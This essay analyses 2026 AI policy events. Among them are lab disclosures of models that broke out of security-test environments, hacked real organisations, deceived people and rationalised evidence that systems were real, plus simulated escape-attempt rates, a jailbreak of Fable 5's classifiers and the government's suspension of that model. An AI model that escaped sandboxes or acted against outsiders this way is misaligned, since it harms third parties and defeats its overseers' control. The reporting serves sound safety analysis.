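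The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold guess. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that algorithms were improving by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate, a model with V3's abilities should have been only about three times cheaper, which would put DeepSeek well ahead of the trend. Amodei thought that progress had sped up since 2020, and the older figure left out better hardware. Prices offer some support for the faster rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, outscored it on nearly every benchmark at about a tenth of the price, though prices don't directly measure training costs. Amodei also declined to give Sonnet's exact cost, had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor, and acknowledged that outsiders could not check how much data DeepSeek had used. 404 Media suspected that R1's true cost was much higher than it appeared, which would make DeepSeek's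 achievement even less surprising.

The timing also supports Amodei's argument. Most of the news about cost had come out with V3 in December, when the market barely reacted. R1 added a second stage of training, which Amodei thought had probably been very cheap, and DeepSeek later put that stage's cost at $294,000 in a paper in *Nature*. Amodei told ChinaTalk that many of the people alarmed by R1 had not been following the field and had started paying attention because the company was Chinese. They had missed the earlier price falls, so this one looked like a break with the past.

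However, the company's nationality was evidence about how far behind Chinese labs were. Amodei agreed that a Chinese company had never before been the first to show the expected savings, and that this mattered geopolitically. People who had assumed that Chinese labs were years behind had good reason to change their minds, even if people worried about the cost of AI had learned little. Amodei seems to have changed his mind too, writing that the releases made export controls on chips "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that DeepSeek was an expected point on a known curve, unless the news was that a Chinese company had reached it.

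### The disclosures of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Other companies then reported that their models had reached real systems during security tests. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, said on 30 July that this was becoming "something of a pattern". By late September a newspaper reader could easily have believed that AI models were breaking into companies more and more often.

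The dates look different if one goes by when the events happened:

| Disclosure | Made public in 2026 | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | 30 July | April 2026 onwards |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | 9 September | January 2026 |
| OpenAI, six cases of other misbehaviour | 16 September | October 2025 onwards |
| Google, three incidents | 18 September | May 2026 |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began looking for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its case. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Google had known of its cases for weeks before it confirmed them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular, the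 outside company that ran the tests, told the affected labs in late July. Google confirmed the incidents only when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. It said it had no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).

The incidents also had a common cause. Irregular's tests had left internet access open by mistake, and The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches at several labs were all part of the same issue. Meta's case was one of them, and Meta said its model had neither escaped a sandbox nor carried out a sophisticated attack, according to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). For estimating how often test environments fail, the disclosures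 are therefore closer to repeated reports of one fault than to evidence of several. They are better evidence of what models do when given internet access by mistake, since different companies had trained the models. Google's models stopped once they identified the targets as real, but one of Anthropic's continued.

More searching would be enough to produce a run like this. The number of incidents the public hears about is roughly:

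runs × incidents per run × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose labs carry out a million test runs a year, ten of those runs go wrong, and the labs detect and disclose one. If they search harder the next year and disclose nine, the public sees nine times as many incidents, though the models behave as before.

Anthropic later published enough to check some of these terms. After its first search missed the January incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many, and found all four known incidents but no others as severe. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same method works here. The first search found three incidents and the second found four, including all three from the first, so the standard formula gives an estimate of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4 incidents in total. There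 is therefore no sign of a large number of undiscovered serious cases, although the numbers are tiny and both searches used AI to sift the transcripts, so they may have missed the same incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes further incidents that the company judged much less severe. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that one of them, a false tip to a police department, happened on 18 July and that Anthropic learned of it on 28 September. OpenAI has had similar delays. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that in August the company found a June intrusion into an Australian government portal, and that it has notified dozens of outside organisations in a review that will last months. More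 old incidents will probably come out, and they will look new when they do.

Some evidence surfaced without anyone searching for it. On 28 July, security monitoring at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) picked up unusual traffic from a test that was still running. AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, while the five other models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused material that earlier ones had left online, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. But AISI had never seen models try to deceive real people in this way.

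Comparing several models on the same test removes the effect of searching. Anthropic did this with a simulated task that tempted models to break out of their environment. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to in 56% of runs, Opus 4.7 in 48%, Opus 4.8 in 35% and Opus 5 in 15%. Mythos 5 did not fit this trend, at 59%, but its successor, Mythos 5.1, was at zero. So the newest models behaved better on this test even as disclosures accumulated. This does not settle whether the risk was falling, because a model may behave differently when it suspects a simulation, and a more capable model can do more damage when it does break out.

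Arguably, the most worrying news of September came from a closer study of three old incidents rather than from the extra incidents. In July, Anthropic had described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, since the models had believed they were in a simulation. After the closer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real.

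In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blames "a combination" of weak controls and faster progress. To separate the two, labs would have to keep the same definition of an incident throughout and publish, for each model and month, how many runs could have reached the internet, how many they searched, and how often their search catches incidents that staff have planted as a test. OpenAI's six reports do not include these figures, and the company warns that they do not show how common the behaviour is (*OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, Hürriyet Daily News). The count should also include searches that find nothing. METR (2026) reported in August, in a note at the top of a post about something else, that an initial scan of its own tests had found no agents hacking outsiders.

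### Warnings that stop working

Perceived threats can also move too little. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with local false-alarm rates. About three quarters of warnings were false. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people, presumably because fewer of them took shelter. The effect may be weaker for small differences. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested how people used forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. Slightly reducing false alarms did not improve their decisions, but telling them the probability of frost did.

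Near misses can be as misleading as false alarms. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to assess a space mission manager who had skipped some checks. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story. When the mission survived a problem only by luck, people rated the manager about as highly as when nothing had gone wrong, and much more highly than when the mission failed.

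AISI similarly admits that it had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The experience with GPT-2, which sceptics still bring up, is a poor guide to models that can break into companies. OpenAI held that language model back in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it in full that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

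A run of harmless incidents is good evidence of safety only if the risk is staying the same. Suppose each generation of models has one incident, and the chance that it causes serious harm starts at 1% and doubles every generation. There is an 86% chance that the first four incidents will all be harmless. A board that relaxed after them would face a 16% chance of serious harm from the fifth.

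## What do abrupt reversals cost, and when are they right?

AI developers have not been reversing their strategies long enough for anyone to measure the costs well, but researchers have closely studied several reversals in other fields. Critics say Germany overreacted when it closed its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident, and many said the same of the governments that paused two Covid vaccines in 2021. American regulators drew criticism for acting too slowly when they left the Boeing 737 MAX in service until a second one crashed.

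### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Around 2000, a German government of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated a plan to close every nuclear reactor by 2022. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the newest ones, which put off the last closure until the 2030s. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. About 250,000 Germans protested in the following weeks. The government suspended the extension almost at once and took eight older reactors offline for testing. By May it had decided to close those eight for good and the other nine by 2022.

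The German reactors were the same as before, so it was mostly the perceived threat that had changed. Fukushima did supply some evidence, since it showed that a rich country with experienced engineers could lose control of a reactor.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what the closures cost. They collected hourly data on German electricity from 2010 to 2017 and trained a machine-learning model to predict how much each power station would generate in given conditions. They then compared its predictions with and without the closures. Germany lost about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal. These were the yearly costs:

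| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Savings on nuclear waste and accident risk | −0.2 |
| Total (differs slightly because of rounding) | 12.2 |

The first row represents about 1,100 extra deaths a year, each valued at $7.9 million. At $3 million each, the total falls to $6.4 billion. A second method, using readings from pollution monitors near the power stations, estimated about half as much damage from deaths. The published version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. It uses data up to 2019, according to *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022).

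Estimates of total deaths vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* puts the figure at 5,800, while WePlanet (2026), a campaign group that supports nuclear power, puts it at 24,000. Part of the gap probably comes from different views of what replaced the reactors. WePlanet attributes 98% of the replacement electricity to coal until 2023, but coal's share in the results of Jarvis and colleagues is only about two thirds.

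Defenders of the phase-out object to the comparison. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) points out that Germany had cut emissions most in electricity, the sector where it was closing reactors. It calls the idea that Germany could have closed its coal plants first "revisionist history". Nobody can observe what Germany would otherwise have done, but any estimate of a policy's cost needs such a comparison. Emissions might have fallen further with the reactors running. Jarvis and colleagues also tested the possibility that the closures had pushed Germany to build more wind and solar power. Accounting for this reduced their cost estimate by only about 15%.

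A government might accept these costs to avoid a disaster, and Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely the disaster would have to be to justify them. Closing the reactors about ten years early would cost roughly $250 billion over 21 years, and a high estimate for the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion. The closures would therefore break even if they prevented a one-in-three chance of an accident on that scale, or roughly one in ten if the closures' cost were at the low end of the published range. They cite an estimate that the whole world has a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its share of the risk over 21 years was between 0.4% and 1%. Even a very cautious government would struggle to justify the closures on these figures.

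However, this is the cost of closing reactors early, not of changing course abruptly. If Merkel's government had kept to the 2000 plan, Germany would have burned much of the same coal, only somewhat later. Arguably, the 2010 extension was the real reversal, and the government returned to its old strategy in 2011.

Reversing twice within a year also wasted preparation. Power companies had started to invest because of the extension, and in 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the government owed them compensation for some of that money. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, mostly for electricity that their reactors would never generate. The companies also had good reason to trust the next promise about energy policy less, though these studies did not measure that.

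### The vaccine pauses of 2021

By 10 March 2021 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, had received 30 reports of blood clots among about 5 million people who had taken the AstraZeneca vaccine. That total was not alarming, because about 1,800 people per million develop a deep vein clot each year in France, and at that rate 5 million people would have well over 100 cases a week even without a vaccine. But a vaccine can cause a rare kind of clot without noticeably raising the total. Some patients had a very unusual combination of clots and a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot.

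Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, counted 19 countries that paused the vaccine in mid-March and 9 that did not. The European Medicines Agency concluded on 18 March that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed after about a week, though Denmark and Norway never did. In April, 12 of the 28 countries restricted the vaccine to certain age groups, so the worry behind the pause had some basis.

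The United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April, after six cases of a similar clotting syndrome. By the time the pause ended ten days later, doctors had reported 15 cases in about 8 million doses, and three of the patients had died. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021) report in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* that 13 of the 15 were women under 50. For every million doses given to women of that age, the vaccine would cause about seven cases and prevent six deaths from Covid, compared with one case and 394 deaths prevented for every million doses given to older women. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning. The agencies also used the pause to tell doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, the usual drug.

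The direct harm of a pause depends mostly on its length. Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021), in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19*, simulated the epidemic with and without 100,000 AstraZeneca injections a day for 500 days. In their model, stopping completely caused about 9,000 extra deaths in Italy and 1,200 in France. To estimate the most deaths that clots could cause, they assumed that the vaccine caused all the reported cases and that every case was fatal, which gave 300 deaths in each country. But the model included no other vaccines, and the actual pauses lasted only days, so these figures are a poor guide to the harm that the pauses did.

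In the model that MacNeil and colleagues describe, resuming vaccination at half the previous rate would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths over six months. In proportion, ten days at the full rate would prevent roughly 60 to 160. The American pause may therefore have led to that many deaths if nobody made up the missed vaccinations later, and fewer if some people did.

Many experts were more worried about trust, and public opinion did change quickly. MacNeil and colleagues cite polls in which the share of Americans willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% during it. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) cites YouGov polls in which the share of people in Italy who thought AstraZeneca's vaccine unsafe rose by 27 percentage points to 43% within three weeks. The paper's own survey of 35,390 people in 28 countries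 found that reluctance to take any Covid vaccine rose by about 7 points more in countries that suspended AstraZeneca's than in those that kept using it.

The damage was probably brief. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) compared Europeans' answers week by week and found that hesitancy rose by 4 points just after the suspension, but the rise soon faded. It was concentrated among people who already had little trust in science, while those with high trust hardly reacted. In the United States, *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant grew by 0.7 points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. Part of this growth may have come from willing people getting vaccinated and leaving the group.

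Jain and Lorgelly studied what people did rather than what they said, comparing the change in vaccinations in countries that paused with the change in those that did not. The share of adults with a first dose was about half a percentage point lower where governments had paused, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doses were scarce that spring, so some people could have lost interest without slowing the programme. People in the nine countries that did not pause also read the news, and if it put them off too, the comparison would miss part of the effect.

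These pauses were arguably not reversals. Drug regulators routinely investigate safety signals, and stopping for a week to do so can be part of their existing strategy. The case for calling them reversals is stronger in Europe, where national governments paused while both the EMA and the World Health Organization favoured continuing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had sent false readings to MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond.

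The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes an FAA risk analysis, completed on 3 December, which found that even with the directive in force, the uncorrected design flaw could cause more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's 30-year life. The FAA expected Boeing to fix the flaw by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes.

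The FAA's numbers make the decision to wait look less strange. Its estimate of 15 crashes covered 30 years and a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, but airlines had fewer than 400 by March. If each aircraft carried the same risk each year, the chance of a crash between December and July was only about 2% to 5%. Aerospace America reported that Steve Dickson, who later ran the agency, told Congress that the FAA had believed the directive was enough.

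But the analysis assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If 1 in 10 failed, the chance of a crash by July would be about 20% to 40%. There was already some reason to doubt the assumption. The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew had saved it with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Two crews are a tiny sample, but one failure among the two known to have faced the problem would be unlikely if the failure rate were 1%. Boeing had stronger evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

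After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA at first saw "no basis" for grounding the aircraft. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) notes that the European Union, China, Australia and others banned it within 48 hours. Canada followed on 13 March, and the United States hours later, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. The FAA's *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) cites new evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data.

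That evidence was real, and it linked the two crashes. But the flaw was the same in December as in March, and the FAA had already estimated how many people it might kill. Better use of the earlier evidence could have justified grounding the aircraft before the second crash, which would have prevented 157 deaths. The FAA was still right to change course in March, even though it did so abruptly, embarrassingly, and after a public outcry.

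### When to wait for stronger evidence

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 25% chance that criminals are using its model for cyberattacks, and an investigation will settle the question in a month. Restricting access for that month would cause 4 units of loss from reduced use. Leaving access open would cause 24 units of harm if the threat is real, so the expected harm is 25% of 24, or 6 units. If changing course causes no loss of its own, the lab should restrict access now, because 4 is less than 6.

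However, changing course usually has a cost too. Staff drop other work, customers have to rebuild their systems, and some customers stop trusting the lab. Suppose this costs 12 units. Restricting access now then costs 16. A lab that waits incurs the 12 only if the threat turns out to be real, so the expected cost of waiting is 25% of 36, or 9. The lab should therefore wait, even though the threat and the evidence are the same as before.

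In general, the lab should act at once only if the probability of a real threat is greater than:

(switching cost + lost use) ÷ (switching cost + harm while waiting)

| Situation | Switching cost | Harm while waiting | Act at once above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing course is free | 0 | 24 | 17% |
| Changing course is costly | 12 | 24 | 44% |
| Costly, and the harm is irreversible | 12 | 240 | 6% |

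The last row shows how irreversible harm can outweigh the switching cost. If the criminals could steal the model's weights during the month, they could keep using them after the lab restricted access. The harm from waiting would then include everything they later did with the weights, so even a small chance of theft would justify acting immediately.

The formula assumes that lifting the restrictions has no downside. If lifting them has downsides too, the lab should also want good evidence before doing so, which is the reason for a two-threshold rule. The formula also assumes that the lab will learn something by waiting. The FAA already knew that MCAS needed a new design and was waiting for Boeing to finish it, so it accepted the risk of delay for little useful information.

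Policy responses can be irreversible, just as harms can. When Germany took eight reactors offline in March 2011, it could still have restarted them after the tests. Within about three months of the Fukushima accident, it gave up that option by choosing permanent closure, before anyone could have learned much about what the accident meant for German reactors. A temporary measure is often a better first response to an alarm, provided that somebody has decided what to find out while it is in place and when it will end.

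### How far the cases apply to AI developers

A lab that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours and restore it just as quickly, so withdrawal is more like pausing a vaccine than closing a reactor. The lab can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published, because anyone may have a copy. The case for caution is therefore much stronger before the weights are published.

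The German closures did so much harm because Germany burned coal instead, and a lab should ask what its users will turn to if it withdraws a model. If they move to a rival's model with weaker safeguards, the withdrawal may do more harm than good. If they move to an equally safe model, much as Americans could take another vaccine in April 2021, the direct harm is small.

AI developers have a weaker case for waiting than the vaccine regulators had, partly because their evidence is usually much worse. The EMA could reach a view within days because doctors had given millions of doses and reported side effects to a central system. A lab may learn very little in a month, since successful criminals try to hide what they have done. An attacker who knows that a lab will wait for better evidence can also use the delay, whereas the risk of clots from a dose did not depend on what regulators decided.

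The surveys measured public trust in a vaccine after officials had paused to check it, so they are of limited use for predicting how much other companies or governments would trust an AI developer that had dropped a promise, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. The German power companies are a closer comparison because they had spent money relying on a promise, but they are only one case.

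The 737 MAX is probably the closest match to an AI lab with a worrying test result. Every aircraft had the same flaw, as every copy of a model does, and the manufacturer kept delivering more while it worked on a correction. The safety case depended on how pilots would respond in an emergency, and a simulator test had already cast doubt on it. The House Transportation Committee could not establish which of the FAA's senior leaders had known about the December analysis, because the agency would not say. A lab could have the same problem if its testers record a serious risk but their report doesn't have to be read by anyone who can withdraw the model.

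## How did governments and labs respond to the security alarms of 2026?

In June 2026, after a worrying test result reached officials, the US government forced Anthropic's newest models out of use three days after their release and kept its restrictions in place for 18 days. In December it faced a different alarm, after AI companies found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The government already had a plan for replacing that encryption and mostly had to speed it up, whereas in June it had no comparable plan for withdrawing a model.

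### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was available to the public and used classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests for help with cyberattacks.

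According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to look for security flaws, which could come from a defender or an attacker. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger than in any earlier launch, although it knew the refusals would frustrate legitimate users. A minor jailbreak gets past the block only for requests in the margin, while a universal one unlocks a class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic said at the launch that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak.

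Researchers at Amazon soon found one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred it from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

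Officials gave their reasons through the press. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that Anthropic did not take requests to fix the problem seriously enough. Officials had told the company that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. They also believed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyberattack abilities of Mythos 5. A person close to Anthropic disputed much of this, saying that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

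Anthropic replied on the evening of the directive that the weakness was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the demonstration the company reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The company later ran tests to support its claim, and all eight of the other models it tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

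These tests suggest that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as well short of cutting-edge. However, all eight models could do the task, so it doesn't show whether the same technique would have worked on the harder tasks that only Mythos 5 could manage. Anthropic and the officials disagreed about this, the most important fact in the case. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no such abilities, and the officials said that it had.

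On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for what Fortune (2026) describes as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could approve each organisation that used it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once if the classifier blocks 99% of them, and about a 10% chance if it blocks 99.9%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic watches for people who keep trying. The figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it is a poor measure of how well Fable 5 would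 resist a new one. Better evidence of that comes from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which tried both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought them extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
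- It will tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with them and with other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. In return, the company no longer needed a licence.

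### What had changed at each step

| Date | Event | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | The model and its safeguards were new |
| 12 June | Directive and shutdown | Officials had a report of a jailbreak and were alarmed |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 partly restored | Officials had two more weeks of evidence and had approved the users |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Fable 5 had a new classifier, and Anthropic had made its commitments |

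Anthropic described changes to the classifiers but none to the model. The evidence changed on 12 June, but by how much depends on the kind of jailbreak Amazon had found.

Suppose officials had believed before the release that Fable 5's safeguards had a 10% chance of being seriously weak. Anthropic had warned that people would find narrow jailbreaks, so the chance of one appearing within days was perhaps 90% even if the safeguards were sound, and close to 100% if they were weak. Finding one should have raised the estimate only from 10% to 11%. A universal jailbreak would have been much stronger evidence. If the chance of finding one was 2% with sound safeguards and 50% with weak ones, the estimate should have risen to about 74%. The officials reacted as though the evidence was close to that of a universal jailbreak, while Anthropic thought it was only that of a narrow one.

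The new classifier can be read in the same two ways. If Amazon's technique unlocked only routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintained, then blocking it did little to reduce the risk, and the classifier also stops more harmless coding requests. In that case, the main change between 12 and 30 June was that officials learned more and became less worried. If the officials were right about the technique, the classifier fixed a serious weakness. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick saying that the decision followed an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, which is consistent with either reading.

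Officials also said that they had lost trust in Anthropic. Trust can rest on evidence, and Anthropic's behaviour on 12 June was relevant to the risk because a developer that is slow to answer calls about a small flaw may also be slow with a large one. The two sides disagreed about this behaviour too. A person close to Anthropic said that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

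### A recall without a rule

Lawyers objected more to the government's methods than to its worry. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that certain exports need a licence, and it has often done this to stop sales of chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. The order covered every foreign national in the world and applied to models that had previously been under no export controls. The government also did not publish the order.

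The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the order's legal basis. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about technology that might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to everyone who was not American. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and companies still relied on that advice. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

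Members of Congress also asked about the order. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, describes it as an apparently significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the whole industry. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

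Nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had followed their strategy or reversed it, because outsiders knew of no rule for when to recall a model. The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for working with developers on new models. Ten days later the department used compulsory controls. This looks like a reversal, though officials might reply that they had always meant to use compulsion if the voluntary process failed.

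The lack of a rule also invited suspicion. Just Security notes that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and that some people wondered whether the government was singling the company out. A published standard would have let outsiders check whether the government was treating Anthropic like everyone else. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking." According to CyberScoop, he considered the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable.

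The companies began drafting a standard of their own. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each one on four questions:

- How much does it let people do that they could not do with existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
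- How easily can people find out about it?

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two questions. The officials would probably have scored it high on the first, and both sides would at least have seen from the scale which fact they needed to check. But a developer has an interest in giving its own model's jailbreaks low scores, so somebody else should probably do the scoring. Anthropic also promises to respond immediately to the most severe jailbreaks "upon confirmation of severity", but the argument in June was about what to do before anyone had confirmed it.

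### The case for acting fast

The officials had a reasonable case for acting before they fully understood Amazon's report. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, and Anthropic had made it available to hundreds of millions of people. If the bypass had been broad, attackers could have started using it that weekend. Despite its legal doubts, Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave the government a factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services.

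We can test this argument with the formula from the vaccine and aircraft cases. Suppose that suddenly withdrawing Fable 5 causes 4 units of disruption, plus 1 more for every three days it is unavailable, and that a broad jailbreak would do 50 units of harm in three days. Officials should then withdraw it at once if they think the chance of a broad jailbreak is above (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 50), or about 9%. That threshold is fairly low, and officials who had just heard from Amazon's experts could well have believed the chance was higher.

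Once the model is offline, the first 4 units are lost. Keeping it offline for another three days loses only 1 more, while restoring it too early would risk the 50 units of harm and a second disruption. The suspension should therefore continue until the chance of a broad jailbreak falls below about 1 ÷ 54, or 2%. So it can be sensible to require stronger evidence to lift a suspension than to impose one, even if nobody is trying to save face. But each day that skilled testers tried and failed to do anything dangerous with the technique made a broad jailbreak less likely. This argument easily justifies a suspension of a few days. Whether it justifies 18 days depends on how quickly the testers made progress, and neither side has published enough to show that.

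Export controls were also a poor tool for the purpose, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have obeyed the order in full and still left Fable 5 open to American attackers. The order also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems, although Amazon's report was about Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick seems to have used export controls because he lacked a more suitable power. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

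### The cryptography findings of December

Much of the internet's encryption depends on mathematical problems that no one can solve in a reasonable time. Researchers have known for decades that large quantum computers, if built, could solve some of them. Governments had therefore started moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed." The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They gave no details of the weaknesses or how they had found them. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber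 Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

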